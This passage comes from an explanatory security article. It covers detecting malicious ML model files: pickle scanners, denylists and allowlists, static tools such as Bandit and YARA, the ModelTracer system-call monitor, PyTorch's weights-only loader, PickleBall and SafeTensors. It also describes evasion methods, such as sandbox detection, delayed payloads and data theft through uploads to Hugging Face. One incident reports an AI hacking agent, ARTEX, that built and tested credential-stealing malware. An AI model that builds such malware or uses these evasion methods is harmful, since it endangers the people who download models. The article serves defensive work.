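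The developers do not present scanning as complete protection. Hugging Face says its import scan is "not 100% foolproof" and that it maintains its lists on a best-effort basis. Protect AI calls occasional scanning "a great first step" and recommends that companies scan a model before working on it, after training, and before deploying it. Repeated scans can catch tampering between these stages and attacks added to the list since the last scan, but not attacks missing from the list.

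Scanning is a worthwhile first layer. It uses almost no resources per file, and in both tests it caught most of the malicious models it could read. It also makes attackers work harder, because they have to find an unlisted function or an unusual archive format instead of calling `eval`. But users may wrongly treat a clean result as proof that a file is safe.

### Why longer lists raise false alarms

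When a scanner misses an attack, the obvious response is to add the function the attack used to the denylist. The scanner will still flag every file it flagged before, so the longer list can only reduce the number of missed attacks, and can only increase the number of false alarms or leave it unchanged.

The number of false alarms that a new denylist entry adds depends on how many benign models use the function. Qin and colleagues' benchmark contains 92 malicious models and 959 benign ones. Suppose that two of the malicious models get past a scanner by using a certain function, and that 40 of the benign models use it too (both counts are invented). Adding the function to the denylist would lower the false-negative rate by 2.2 percentage points and raise the false-positive rate by 4.2 points. On a real hub, where a far smaller share of models is malicious, the same entry might produce thousands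 of false alarms for each attack it caught.

The first entries on a denylist cause few false alarms, because models rarely need a function that runs operating-system commands. Once those functions are on the list, attackers have a reason to switch to functions that models do need, and blocking these causes more false alarms. PickleScan's denylist already includes `getattr`, which has many harmless uses.

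Another example is `partial`, a function in Python's standard library that takes a function and returns a version with some arguments already filled in. A weather-forecasting model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts uses it to set up layers of its neural network. PickleScan and ModelScan both flagged the model, as did Fickling, a scanner whose very short allowlist led it to flag 99.5% of the benign models it scanned. An attacker could also use `partial` to prepare a harmful call. A denylist can't distinguish the two uses because the function name is the same in both files, so a scanner's developers must either keep flagging the weather model or risk missing the attack.

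## Detecting shell commands and network access

Because a function's name reveals little about its purpose, some detectors look for suspicious behaviour instead. The main warning signs are network connections and shell commands, which are instructions to the operating system like those a person types at a command line. A reverse shell needs both, and code that steals passwords needs a connection to send them to the attacker.

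A detector can search the text of custom loading code for shell commands and network access, or it can run the code and record what happens. Both methods can flag harmless loaders, which also start programs and contact servers.

### What harmless loaders do

Loading a model can require a shell or a network connection for several ordinary reasons.

- Loading code may download the weights, a vocabulary file or a second model that the first one depends on.
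- Some architectures include functions written in C++ or in CUDA, a language for Nvidia's graphics processors. PyTorch can compile these during loading, which means starting a compiler as a separate program.
- A loader may run a command to find out which graphics processor the machine has, or start several processes to read large files in parallel.
- Some publishers require users to log in before downloading a model. Hugging Face's software saves the user's access token, a kind of password, on disk and reads it when needed.

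An attack can take nearly the same steps as a benign loader. It can download its payload from a hub, start a shell instead of a compiler, and read the same access token to steal it. *Hugging Face AI-Agent Breach* (techscoop) describes the same difficulty in monitoring company servers. Downloading a file, contacting an outside server and reading environment variables (settings that the operating system passes to programs, often including passwords) can each look harmless, and the attack becomes visible only when someone connects the events.

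Even clearly unwanted behaviour may not be an attack. HITB (2024) carried an Ars Technica report on roughly 100 Hugging Face models that performed hidden actions when loaded. JFrog, which found them, called ten "truly malicious". Most of the others seemed to be proofs of concept from researchers or curious users. By JFrog's standard, a detector that flagged only those 100 models would have a precision of about 10%, but most users would probably want to block all of them.

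### Which files can run

The largest search for these signs in custom loading code is the January 2026 study by Siddiq and colleagues, which covered about 45,000 repositories on five hubs. The researchers first discarded code that never runs during loading, such as old training scripts, because a shell command there doesn't endanger someone who only loads the model. This left 67,009 of the 128,487 Python files to search.

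The researchers began with the files that a loader imports automatically. From those files, a program called JARVIS built a call graph, which maps the functions that each function calls. The researchers kept everything they could reach through the graph and dropped the rest. For instance, if `modeling_example.py` calls a function in `layers.py`, both files are kept, while a `train.py` that neither of them uses is dropped.

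The map is incomplete because Python programs can choose what to import at runtime, or generate new code and run it. Siddiq and colleagues therefore treat their results as a lower bound. The map probably misses little in ordinary model code, but an attacker has a reason to use these features to hide a call.

### Four tools for reading code

The researchers then ran four programs, none of which executes the code it examines.

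- Bandit converts each Python file into a tree that represents its structure, then looks for risky elements such as `eval`, weak encryption, passwords written into the code and shell commands.
- Semgrep compares code with a library of patterns. A pattern can describe the form of a call without fixing the names of the variables in it.
- CodeQL turns a program into a database that analysts can query. It can follow a value through several functions, for example from a configuration file to a command.
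- YARA, a tool from malware research, searches files for text and byte sequences that analysts have seen in known malware. The researchers used 7,657 rules from 25 public collections.

A hypothetical loader might read a compiler setting from a configuration file, add it to a command, and run the command through a shell to compile an extension. Bandit would flag the shell call, and Semgrep would too if one of its patterns matched it. CodeQL could trace the setting into the command and warn that anyone who controls the configuration file can insert their own commands. YARA would probably find nothing, because the loader contains no text from known malware.

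If an attacker changed the command to send the user's files to a stranger, all four tools could give the same results as before.

### What the tools found

The table gives the results for the 36,697 Hugging Face repositories with custom loading code.

| Tool | Repositories flagged | Most common finding | Share of the tool's findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 2,824 (7.70%) | `assert` statements | 78% |
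| Semgrep | 1,691 (4.60%) | Use of NumPy in PyTorch code | 42% |
| CodeQL | 1,894 (5.16%) | Comparisons that might leak a secret through timing | 98% |
| YARA | 2,562 (6.98%) | Marker of a 3D visualization file format | 83% |

Bandit produced about 95,000 findings, more than three-quarters of them for `assert` statements. An `assert` statement stops the program if a condition is false, for example if two tensors that should have the same shape do not. Bandit reports these statements because Python skips them in optimised mode, which makes them unreliable as security checks. Model developers mostly use them to catch programming mistakes.

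Another 10,097 of Bandit's findings were possible passwords in the code. Many probably come from variables with "token" in their names, which Bandit treats as possible passwords. In a language model's code, though, a token is usually a piece of text, such as a word or a marker for the end of a passage.

The same confusion may explain CodeQL's results. Nearly all its alerts were about timing attacks, in which an attacker guesses a secret by measuring how long a program takes to reject each guess. A program that compares a password one character at a time takes slightly longer when more of the guess is right. That difference can help an attacker work out a password in a login system, but a language model that compares two pieces of text has no secret to protect.

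Only a small part of Bandit's output concerned the network or the shell. On Hugging Face, it flagged 3,803 downloads from the hub as unsafe, typically because they did not specify which version of the files to fetch. Loading code often uses the network for ordinary purposes such as these downloads.

High-severity shell findings were much rarer. OpenCSG had 35 for one kind of shell call, and ModelScope had 12 for another. The most frequent high-severity finding on Hugging Face, a setting for web page templates, appeared 56 times, so no shell rule there can have produced more. A specialist could read all of these findings in a few weeks. But Bandit gives a lower severity to some other ways of starting a program, so the full list of process starts would be longer.

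Semgrep's findings were more relevant to code execution. A third of its findings on Hugging Face concerned pickle in PyTorch code, and 494 (11%) concerned `eval`. Model developers sometimes use `eval` to turn the name of a layer in a configuration file into the layer itself. This is dangerous because anyone who can edit the configuration can run code, but it is usually not an attack.

Bandit flagged 7.70% of the repositories on Hugging Face and 31.92% of those on OpenCSG. `assert` statements dominated the findings on both hubs, so the higher rate on OpenCSG is not evidence that it has more malicious code.

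### How many were malicious

YARA was the only one of the four tools that searched specifically for malware, and 83% of its matches on Hugging Face were for a file format used in 3D engineering. Model repositories have little use for such files, so most of these matches were probably accidental.

The next most common matches were for signs of VirtualBox and QEMU, two programs that run virtual machines (simulated computers inside a real one). Malware often checks for virtual machines because analysts use them to study it safely. But ordinary software may also contain references to these programs, for example to identify the hardware it runs on. The VirtualBox and QEMU rules each matched 1,260 times, and their counts were also equal on ModelScope and PyTorch Hub, which suggests the same files triggered both.

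Siddiq and colleagues do not report a number of confirmed malicious repositories. In their results section, they describe the YARA matches as signs of particular files and environment checks, not as clear evidence of malware. In their conclusion, they refer to the virtual-machine matches as malicious code, but the evidence supports only the more cautious description.

Such tools have low precision regardless of the exact number of attacks. Zhao and colleagues found 91 malicious models in their search of Hugging Face. If Bandit's 2,824 flagged repositories contained 91 attacks, its precision would still be only 3.2%.

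### Insecure code and malicious code

Bandit and most Semgrep and CodeQL rules are designed to find insecure code, which contains a mistake that someone else could exploit, rather than malicious code, which its author wrote to do harm.

A loader that downloads Python files from another person's repository without specifying a version is insecure, even if its publisher means no harm, because anyone who takes over that repository can run code on every user's machine. A loader that reads the user's passwords and sends them over an encrypted connection may contain no coding mistakes, so a tool that looks for mistakes would have little to report.

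Siddiq and colleagues cite an earlier measurement that put Bandit's precision at 90.79%, meaning that about nine in ten of its alerts identified real weaknesses in code. The figure does not measure how many alerts identified attacks.

Insecure code is still worth fixing, since an attacker can exploit an honest publisher's mistake to get into users' machines. But if a warning is about an attack, the user should delete the files and check whether the payload has already run. A scanner that gives insecure code and attacks the same label leaves the user to work out which response is appropriate.

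Siddiq and colleagues also ran PickleScan, ModelScan, ModelAudit and ClamAV on the repositories, and none flagged any of the code that could run when a model is loaded. These tools mainly inspect saved model files, so the lack of warnings is not evidence that the Python code is safe.

### Watching a model load

Dynamic analysis avoids some of the problems of reading code, because a payload still needs the operating system even when its text is disguised. A program must make a system call, which is a request to the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or contact a server. Python packages contain many functions that can start a program, but on Linux nearly all of them use the same system call, `execve`.

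Casey and colleagues built a detector called ModelTracer for their study of 12,973 model files. It loads a model with the usual pickle or PyTorch function, records what happens, and raises an alert if any of four system calls occurs.

| System call | What it does | How a payload might use it |
|---|---|---|
| `execve` | Starts a program | To run a shell |
| `socket` | Creates an endpoint for communication | To prepare a connection |
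| `connect` | Connects the endpoint to an address | To reach the attacker's server |
| `chmod` | Changes a file's permissions | To make a downloaded program executable |

Kellas and colleagues tested ModelTracer on their collection of 84 malicious and 252 benign models. It caught 44 of the malicious models and raised no false alarms. Its alerts were more reliable than ModelScan's in the same test, but it missed 47.6% of the malicious models, while ModelScan missed 10.7%. Removing the mislabelled model that Qin and colleagues later found in this collection would change ModelTracer's miss rate by less than one percentage point.

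Kellas and colleagues attribute the misses to ModelTracer's short list of suspicious system calls. The list leaves out opening, reading and writing files, so ModelTracer passes a model that reads private files or overwrites important ones without starting a program or using the network.

If the list included all file access, the detector would flag every model, because every loader opens files, including the weights, the configuration and the source code of the libraries it uses. A detector could instead watch particular locations, such as the folders where browsers keep passwords, but that would be another incomplete denylist. Hugging Face's saved access token would be an obvious candidate for that denylist, but benign loaders sometimes need to read it.

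### The missing false alarms

Zero false alarms among 252 models is encouraging, but it is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 1.2%. In Casey and colleagues' own survey, the 72 files with harmless sockets made up about 0.6% of the benign files. If false alarms occurred at that rate, a sample of 252 would contain one or two on average, and about a quarter of such samples would contain none, so the two results are consistent.

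Both studies tested saved model files, however, not custom loading code. A pickle file usually rebuilds a model from data already on the disk, so it seldom has a good reason to use the network. Custom loading code has more legitimate reasons to trigger ModelTracer's rules. Downloading weights would trigger the rules for sockets and connections, and compiling an extension would trigger the rule for starting a program. The false-positive rate would almost certainly be higher for such code, but neither study measured it.

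### Attacks that happen outside the test

Dynamic analysis can detect only what code does during the test, so a five-minute test will miss a payload that waits an hour to run. Siddiq and colleagues refer to JFrog's work on payloads that delay their execution or first check what kind of machine they are on.

Claw Times reported on malware from a fake Hugging Face repository that the AI security company HiddenLayer had investigated. The malware checked for virtual machines, sandboxes and debuggers (programs that let an analyst pause and inspect other software). Malware that detects a test can stay inactive until it reaches a real user's machine.

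Some attacks begin only when the user asks the model for an output. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) describes five malicious models that the security company malspark found in November 2026. Their chat templates contained the attack instructions. In two of them, the template made every reply begin with a command to unpack and start a remote-access program hidden at the end of the model file. A test that loaded these models without requesting a reply would have missed the command.

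The publisher added that command on November 26. Earlier downloads contained the hidden program but nothing to start it, so a test run before that date would have found no attack, even if it requested a reply. Like an expert's review, a clean test result applies only to the version of the model that was examined.

Testers can run the model for longer, request several outputs and make the sandbox resemble an ordinary computer. Each measure takes more time per model, and none covers every condition an attacker might choose.

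Testers must also decide whether to allow network access. If they block it, a benign loader that needs to download its weights will stop with an error, and a malicious one may never receive its payload. If they allow it, they see more of what the code does, but a malicious payload can contact the attacker. Testers can reduce the danger by using an isolated machine that holds no real passwords and restricting where it can connect.

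As of October 2025, none of the five hubs that Siddiq and colleagues studied had a comprehensive sandbox for running custom code when a model loads. Users who want one generally have to set it up themselves.

### Stolen data on a trusted site

A detector could reduce false alarms by allowing connections to well-known sites, such as Hugging Face, where many loaders download files, and flagging connections to other addresses. An attack in November 2026 shows the weakness of this rule.

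JFrog described the attack in the post *The Agent That Robbed Itself*, which ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) covers in detail. On November 24, a new account published what appeared to be a version of Llama, Meta's family of language models. The repository's configuration file directed the loader to the attacker's Python files. If a user set `trust_remote_code=True`, those files ran before the loader read any weights.

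The code collected environment variables, details of the machine, and any access token for Kubernetes, a system that companies use to manage programs across many servers. It then uploaded them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face, using a token that the attacker had written into the code. Because the attacker used no separate server that a detector could recognise, a monitor that recorded only the destination would have shown what looked like an ordinary connection from a model loader to a model hub.

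JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI hacking agent called ARTEX had built and tested the malicious model. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's own machine and published its API key and database password. JFrog did not identify the person directing the agent.

Five hours after the first model appeared, the same account published another that contained no weights. A pickle scanner therefore had nothing to inspect, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign that the attack had reached a real victim.

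An earlier attack also used the hub this way. VPNCentral's *Malicious npm package abused Hugging Face for both payload delivery and stolen-data* describes a package for JavaScript developers that downloaded its payload from a public Hugging Face repository and uploaded stolen files to private datasets there. Both the download and the uploads looked like normal use of the site.

The direction of the traffic is a better test. Loading a model may require downloading files from Hugging Face, but it should not require uploading any. ThreatRoundup advises companies to let their model-loading servers download from Hugging Face but block uploads to repositories. This would have stopped the theft even if nobody had recognised the code as malicious.

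Connections to Hugging Face are encrypted, so a monitor that reads only the address cannot distinguish an upload from a download. To do that, the company's proxy, a server that relays its network traffic, has to decrypt the request. Training programs also legitimately upload finished models, so the block on uploads should apply to machines that only load models. Preventing theft through other sites requires a separate restriction on where those machines can connect.

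Static tools could have found parts of this attack. Bandit's check for passwords in code might have flagged the attacker's token, but the same check produced more than 10,000 findings in the Hugging Face study. JFrog later published two YARA rules that can find copies of the payload that people have already downloaded. The rules are less likely to detect a new payload that steals the same data in a different way.

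The strongest evidence of theft in this case was that the code read secrets and then put them into an upload. Either step alone has innocent explanations, but there is no reason to combine them when loading a model. The table shows what a detector gains and loses when it relies on a single signal.

| Signal | Catches | Misses | Wrongly flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell or `eval` call in the code | Payloads that openly use familiar functions | Disguised calls, and theft through ordinary file and network functions | Code that compiles extensions or looks up layers by name |
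| Outside input reaching a risky function | Mistakes that a third party could exploit | Payloads whose author wrote the whole command in advance | Risky code that only handles trusted settings |
| Text or bytes from known malware | Copies of payloads that analysts have studied | New or substantially rewritten payloads | Accidental matches and harmless hardware checks |
| Program started during loading | Reverse shells and system commands, even in disguised code | Payloads that stay within Python or run later | Compilers and hardware checks |
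| Socket or connection during loading | Reverse shells, payload downloads and uploads of stolen data | Damage to local files, and connections made later | Weight downloads and local network tests |
| Permission change during loading | Downloaded programs that the payload makes executable | Payloads that need no new program | Installation of legitimate helper programs |
| Credentials read during loading | Theft of passwords and keys from watched locations | Theft from other locations, and attacks that steal nothing | Loaders that use a saved login |
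| Upload to a hub during loading | Theft through a trusted site | Theft through other servers | Programs that also publish trained models |

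## The case for permitting only expected operations

A detector is designed to identify operations that are part of an attack. A restricted loader instead blocks any operation that isn't needed to load that kind of model, so nobody has to judge the publisher's intent.

An allowlist is also easier to complete than a denylist, because it has to name only the functions that ordinary models use. Most of the popular models on Hugging Face use the same few imports, according to *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner*, a post by Trail of Bits, the security company that develops Fickling. Users also notice a missing allowlist entry at once, because a benign model won't load, while a gap in a denylist may go unnoticed until an attacker has used it.

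### PyTorch's weights-only loader

PyTorch added a restricted loader in 2022 as an option, `weights_only=True`, and made it the default in version 2.6. The loader replaces Python's own pickle machine with a smaller one. Comments and code in the PyTorch 2.6 source show how it treats the risky instructions.

1. When a file names an item to import, the loader looks for the name in a fixed table instead of asking Python to find it. If the name is missing, loading stops with an error.
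2. When the file calls a function, the loader checks again that the function is in the table.
3. BUILD works only on types in the table, and APPEND works only on lists.
4. Any instruction that the loader does not implement also stops the load. These include the instructions that fetch a callable by number from a registry, which Qin and colleagues used to hide a function from ModelScan.

In PyTorch 2.13, the table has roughly 140 entries. Most are number formats and types of tensor or storage, and 13 are functions that rebuild tensors. The only entries from Python itself are a few basic types, such as sets and ordered dictionaries, and a function for encoding text. PyTorch's developers included their own function for handling NumPy arrays but left out NumPy's functions because they don't control what those do.

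The two-number tensor described earlier loads normally because `_rebuild_tensor_v2` is in the table. A YOLO model that needs `getattr` and a malicious file that uses it both stop at the import, before the function can run. The loader never examines the arguments, so it cannot treat the two files differently.

Users can add entries to the table, but PyTorch keeps a denylist of four modules that give access to the operating system or to Python's own settings. The loader blocks those modules even if a user tries to add something from them.

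Kellas and colleagues measured how often models use callables that the default table omits. They took the 1,500 most popular Hugging Face repositories that offered models only as pickle files, and could list the callables for 1,426. In 219 of these (15.4%), at least one model used a callable outside the table. Users downloaded those 219 repositories 79.6 million times in a month.

The figure may overstate how often users run into trouble, because it counts a repository even if only one of its files is refused. Some repositories include a pickle file of training settings that isn't needed to use the model. But the survey covered only popular repositories, and models for unusual purposes may need unlisted callables more often.

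### PickleBall

A longer shared list of permitted functions would let more models load, but it would also give every attacker more functions to use. Kellas and colleagues instead wrote PickleBall, a program that makes a separate list for each library. A flair model can then use flair's classes, but a file presented as a YOLO model cannot.

PickleBall assumes that the user trusts the library and knows which class of model the file should contain. It reads the library's source code, starting from that class, and builds one list of permitted imports and another of permitted calls. As it does so, it works through a queue of classes to examine.

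- If the class has its own method for saving itself, that method names the function that will rebuild the object. PickleBall adds the function to both lists, then queues the types of the function's arguments and of any state it restores.
- If the class has no such method, PickleBall adds the class to the permitted imports. It then queues the class's subclasses and the types of all its attributes, including inherited ones.

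Each class enters the queue only once, so the process always ends. The small invented library described earlier, in which a `Model` class holds a `Tensor`, can serve as an example.

| Class examined | Own saving method? | Permitted imports gain | Permitted calls gain | Added to the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Model` | No | `Model` | Nothing | `Tensor` |
| `Tensor` | Yes | `read_weights_to_tensor` | `read_weights_to_tensor` | No further classes, since a filename is plain text |

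A file from this library can therefore import two items and call one of them. A detector might flag a function that opens files, but PickleBall permits that function because the library's tensors need it. A function that runs operating-system commands is on neither the list of permitted imports nor the list of permitted calls.

The separate lists of permitted imports and calls limit the damage when the analysis permits too much, which it often does. For the current YOLO library, PickleBall permitted 1,816 imports, although the 51 YOLO models in the test used only 63. It permitted only 61 calls. It permitted between 61 and 64 calls for each of the 16 libraries, probably because most of those calls came from PyTorch's own table, which the researchers reused for code that their analysis could not read.

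The analysis can also permit too little. Python lets a program attach new attributes to an object after creating it, and publishers rarely release the training program that did so. PickleBall therefore keeps loading a file that imports an unlisted item, but replaces the item with an inert stand-in that records its name. If any code later calls the stand-in or reads from it, PickleBall raises a security error.

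Twelve flair models loaded this way. They carried training records that the analysis had missed, but they didn't need them to label text. The stand-ins remain after loading, so they also catch an attacker who replaces one of the model's methods with a forbidden function and waits for the user to call it.

Making the lists took a median of 14 seconds per library on a laptop, and a list needs to be remade only when its library changes. Enforcing the lists made loading about 2% slower. However, the researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand, changing about 10 to 100 lines in each, because their analysis tool could not handle some features of Python. They expect better tools to make these edits unnecessary.

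### The test on 336 models

For each library, the researchers wrote a program that loaded a model and ran it on a sample input. They counted a benign model as a success for PickleBall only if the program finished without an error and gave the same result as with ordinary pickle. They also tested every malicious model against every library's lists.

| | Malicious models stopped | Benign models blocked | False-positive rate |
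|---|---|---|---|
| Weights-only loader | 84 of 84 | 95 of 252 | 37.7% |
| PickleBall | 84 of 84 | 51 of 252 | 20.2% |

On the same models, ModelScan and ModelTracer raised far fewer false alarms but missed nine and 40 malicious models respectively.

The perfect score against attacks is good evidence that existing attacks fail against these loaders, but little evidence of how the loaders would handle attacks designed for them. The attackers had written their files for ordinary pickle, and the two files that the researchers added were designed to fool scanners. None had to work using only what a restricted loader's list permits.

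The false alarms came from only a few libraries.

| Library | Benign models | Loaded by weights-only | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| sentence_transformers | 76 | 76 | 76 |
| YOLOv11 | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| flair | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| MeloTTS | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Ten other libraries | 73 | 73 | 73 |

The weights-only loader accepted every model from 12 libraries and none from the other four. Its false-positive rate therefore depends almost entirely on how many of the sampled models come from those four libraries. Without the 51 YOLOv11 models, the rate would fall from 37.7% to 21.9%, and PickleBall's from 20.2% to 7.5%. The researchers deliberately chose libraries with their own model classes, so the 15.4% from their survey is a better guide to popular pickle models in general, though it counts repositories instead of files.

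The comparison is also slightly unfair to PickleBall, which had to load and run each model, while the weights-only loader only had to load it. PickleBall loaded all eight MeloTTS models but blocked a second pickle file that two of them load when run.

A model with stand-ins might work on one sample input and fail on another. To check for this, the researchers ran the models from the four affected libraries on larger collections of text, speech and photographs. None of the models that had passed the first test used a stand-in, and all gave the same results as with ordinary pickle.

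### Why benign models failed

The quirks that complicate human review also caused PickleBall's false alarms. Kellas and colleagues attribute 44 of the 51 failures to inconsistent module paths in YOLO files. For example, PickleBall's list contained `yolov5.models.common.Conv` but not `models.common.Conv`. Training records caused four more failures, in one flair model and three PyAnnote models. The remaining three failures were in two MeloTTS models and the PyAnnote model with the obsolete class.

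Restricted loaders also reject YOLO models because many of the models need `getattr`, according to Qin and colleagues. Allowing a second name for a class carries little risk if both names lead to the same code, but allowing `getattr` is riskier. It would help benign YOLO models load and also let attackers use the function, because PickleBall checks which function a file calls, not what the file does with it.

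An allowlist of names therefore has the same difficulty with `getattr` as a denylist, but errs towards blocking. YOLO's developers could write a narrower function that fetches only the methods of their own layers, and save new models with it. Models already published would still need `getattr`.

### Fickling's two sets of results

Fickling also uses an allowlist, and its published error rates differ widely. In September 2025, Trail of Bits reported that Fickling passed 99% of clean files and caught every malicious one. But Qin and colleagues found that it flagged 99.5% of the benign models it scanned.

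Trail of Bits had built an allowlist for machine learning by inspecting the imports in 3,000 pickle files from popular Hugging Face repositories. An import qualified only if it met four conditions:

- It cannot run code, or lead to code running, in any form.
- It cannot read or change an object's attributes or items.
- It cannot import anything else or get hold of something Python has already loaded.
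- It cannot start another round of loading, even indirectly.

`getattr` fails the second condition, since reading attributes is all it does.

For the test, Trail of Bits collected clean files from Hugging Face and made the malicious ones by inserting payloads into them. An inserted payload nearly always needs an import that no ordinary model uses, so an allowlist was almost certain to catch these files. The 99% figure is more informative, but it applies to files much like those used to build the list.

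Qin and colleagues almost certainly tested a different list. PyPI's *Fickling* page describes two features. One, which a developer has to switch on, protects machine learning programs by checking imports against the list for machine learning libraries. The other is a general safety check for pickle files. Qin and colleagues attribute their result to a "default allowlist" that permits only a few of Python's built-in items, such as `set` and `bool`. A list that short would reject `_rebuild_tensor_v2`, and therefore nearly every PyTorch model.

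The benchmark results support this explanation. Fickling passed only about five of the 956 benign models it scanned. PyTorch's own table, which is strict, accepts at least 157 of the models in the same benchmark. A list based on the imports in 3,000 popular files would surely include the basic PyTorch functions that those 157 models use.

The 99.5% figure is therefore a good reason for caution about using the general check on models, but it does not measure how the machine learning list performs. No independent team has confirmed the 99% from Trail of Bits' own test. Running the machine learning list on Qin and colleagues' benchmark would give a better estimate. The many YOLO models in that benchmark would probably push the list's false-positive rate well above 1%.

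Fickling's general check, which uses the machine learning allowlist as one of several tests, has also had the opposite problem. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2150* (2026), an entry in a database of software flaws, describes a bug that interfered with the allowlist test. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-14535* explains that Fickling could rate a malicious file "likely safe" if the file used a Python standard library function missing from Fickling's denylist, and one of Fickling's loading functions would then run the payload. Users who thought an allowlist was protecting them were therefore partly relying on a denylist. The bug affected versions up to 0.1.11 and was fixed in 0.1.12.

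### What a blocked user can do

When a restricted loader blocks a model, a user who still wants it has to decide whether to permit the blocked item or switch off the protection. The main objection to these loaders is that either decision seems to need the expertise they were supposed to make unnecessary.

When PyTorch blocks an item in a file, its error message gives the user two options. The user can load the file again without the restriction, which "will likely succeed" but could run arbitrary code, so the user should do this only with a file from a trusted source. Or, if the user trusts the blocked item, they can add it to the table of permitted items.

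The error message names the function to add to the allowlist, but the user has the harder task of judging whether that function is safe with any arguments a stranger might supply. By default, the new entry also applies to every file the program loads afterwards. PyTorch can instead add the entry temporarily, which is safer for a single model.

Permitting everything a file needs can take several attempts. PyTorch has a function that lists the unpermitted items in a file, but it misses types that Python creates during loading. A user who permits everything on the list may still get an error about a NumPy number type, whose name depends on the installed version of NumPy. In the forum thread *UnpicklingError when loading a trained model*, a user had already permitted a NumPy function and still could not load the model.

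Users can switch off the protection with one setting, and PyTorch's developers recommend doing so for some files. In *BC-Breaking Change*, which announced the new default, mikaylagawarecki told users that files containing a whole model object instead of a state dict would now fail, and advised loading them with `weights_only=False`. The same advice appears in PyTorch's current documentation for old files of this kind. Users have to reach an agreement about trust with the publisher themselves.

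In practice, this reduces the protection users get from the loader, despite its perfect score. If 30% of users switched off the protection whenever it blocked a model, the loader would still block every malicious file at first, but 30% of the people who tried to load one would then run its payload. Each benign model that the loader blocks gives users another reason to make a habit of switching off the protection.

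Sometimes a library makes the choice for the user. The maintainers of flair, for example, switched off the restriction in its loading function. Kellas and colleagues attribute such decisions to convenience and pressure from users who want their models to work. A company can override a library's decision by setting `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1` on its machines, which forces PyTorch to use the restricted loader. None of the 18 flair models in the test would then load without additions to the table.

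### Letting maintainers decide

Supporters of restricted loaders can reply that individual users do not have to make this decision. A library's maintainers know which callables its models need and can decide once for everyone.

The amount of work looks manageable. The 219 popular repositories that PyTorch's table did not fully cover used only 36 unlisted callables in total, many from major libraries such as NumPy and transformers. A specialist who studied those 36 would have determined what was safe to permit for repositories with tens of millions of monthly downloads. Some of the 36 might be too dangerous to permit, but users would at least have a considered answer. A review of callables also stays useful longer than a review of files, because a new model that uses the same callables needs no new review.

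Kellas and colleagues suggest that maintainers run PickleBall whenever they release a new version and distribute the resulting lists with the library. They tried this on one library, FlagEmbedding, that had changed since their test. The old and new lists shared 90% of their combined entries, and both allowed the same models to load. Maintainers could also correct mistakes in an outsider's analysis, since they would know about obsolete classes and alternative names.

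Flair complicates this argument, because its maintainers could decide for all users and chose to remove the protection. But PickleBall loaded 17 of the 18 flair models, so a workable list of permitted operations was possible. Maintainers need an easy way to produce such a list and a reason to prefer it to a setting that ends complaints by removing the protection. They also need enough security knowledge to recognise a function that is harmless in their own models but dangerous in an attacker's file.

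Security companies could do part of this work. Trail of Bits invites users to report imports they are unsure about, which its staff will review and add to Fickling's list if possible. This still requires experts, but far fewer than reviewing every file would.

### Attacks that a list does not stop

An attacker might be able to do harm using only permitted operations. In the invented library above, the permitted function opens whatever file the pickle names, so an attacker could point it at a private file instead of the weights. That alone would probably produce only an error or a useless tensor, but a longer list of permitted functions gives an attacker more to combine. Kellas and colleagues compare this to return-to-libc attacks, in which an attacker who cannot add code to a program misuses code already there.

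Nobody seems to have attacked these loaders by combining the functions they permit. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack in 2025, and in 2026 Qin and colleagues knew of none that used PyTorch's table, though researchers have combined supposedly safe functions in other settings. Kellas and colleagues also discuss a 2022 study in which Huang and colleagues developed ways to bypass hand-written restricted loaders for pickle. Against loaders that prevented files from looking up attributes, their method amounted to reading the list of permitted imports by hand, looking for something useful to an attacker. Defenders could check PyTorch's short table the same way, but PickleBall's lists, which permit between 767 and 1,816 imports, would take much longer.

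Flaws in the loader itself are a more immediate concern. In January 2026, Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) described a flaw in PyTorch's weights-only loader. A specially made file could corrupt memory during loading and potentially run the attacker's code, even with the restriction on. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10. PyTorch fixed it in version 2.10.0, but anyone using the restricted loader in an older version is still exposed.

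PyTorch's developers warn in their documentation that the loader might still allow memory corruption, and that a file can load correctly but contain an object that causes corruption when other code uses it. The loader also doesn't protect against files designed to crash a program or exhaust the machine's resources.

Restricted pickle loaders do not affect custom loading code, which Python runs directly. Even a perfect list of permitted pickle operations would therefore not have stopped the fake Llama model of November 2026.

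## The case for formats that carry no code

Specialists, scanners and restricted loaders all try to decide which instructions in a model file are safe to run. Supporters of data-only formats want publishers to stop including instructions at all. If a model file contains only numbers and their labels, nobody has to judge the publisher's intent before loading it, and a harmless file has no code for a scanner to flag by mistake.

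### What SafeTensors stores

SafeTensors is the main format that carries no code. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), a file consists of a JSON header of up to 100 MB followed by the raw numbers. The header gives each tensor's name, number format, shape and position in the data. Publishers can also add notes, which the loader treats as plain text.

The tensor containing 1.0 and 2.0 would need one entry in the header.

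| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Name | `example` |
| Number format | 32-bit floating point (four bytes per number) |
| Shape | 2 |
| Position | From byte 0 to byte 8 |

The loader checks the header against the data. Two four-byte numbers should take up eight bytes, which matches the stated position. The tensors must also follow one another without gaps, and the file must end where the last tensor does. The loader then passes the numbers to PyTorch or another framework.

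The pickle version of this tensor contained the name of a function for rebuilding it and an instruction to call that function. A SafeTensors header has no field for a function, and the loader builds every tensor with its own code. If an attacker wrote the name of an operating-system function in the header, the loader would treat it as a tensor's label.

Developers also had practical reasons to switch to SafeTensors. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that loading is around 100 times faster on a CPU, and a program can read one tensor without loading the rest. SafeTensors is now the default format for distributing models on Hugging Face, and its maintainers are working with PyTorch's developers to make it available within PyTorch. Restricted loaders don't offer such benefits, and users mostly notice them when they block something.

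### The 2023 audit

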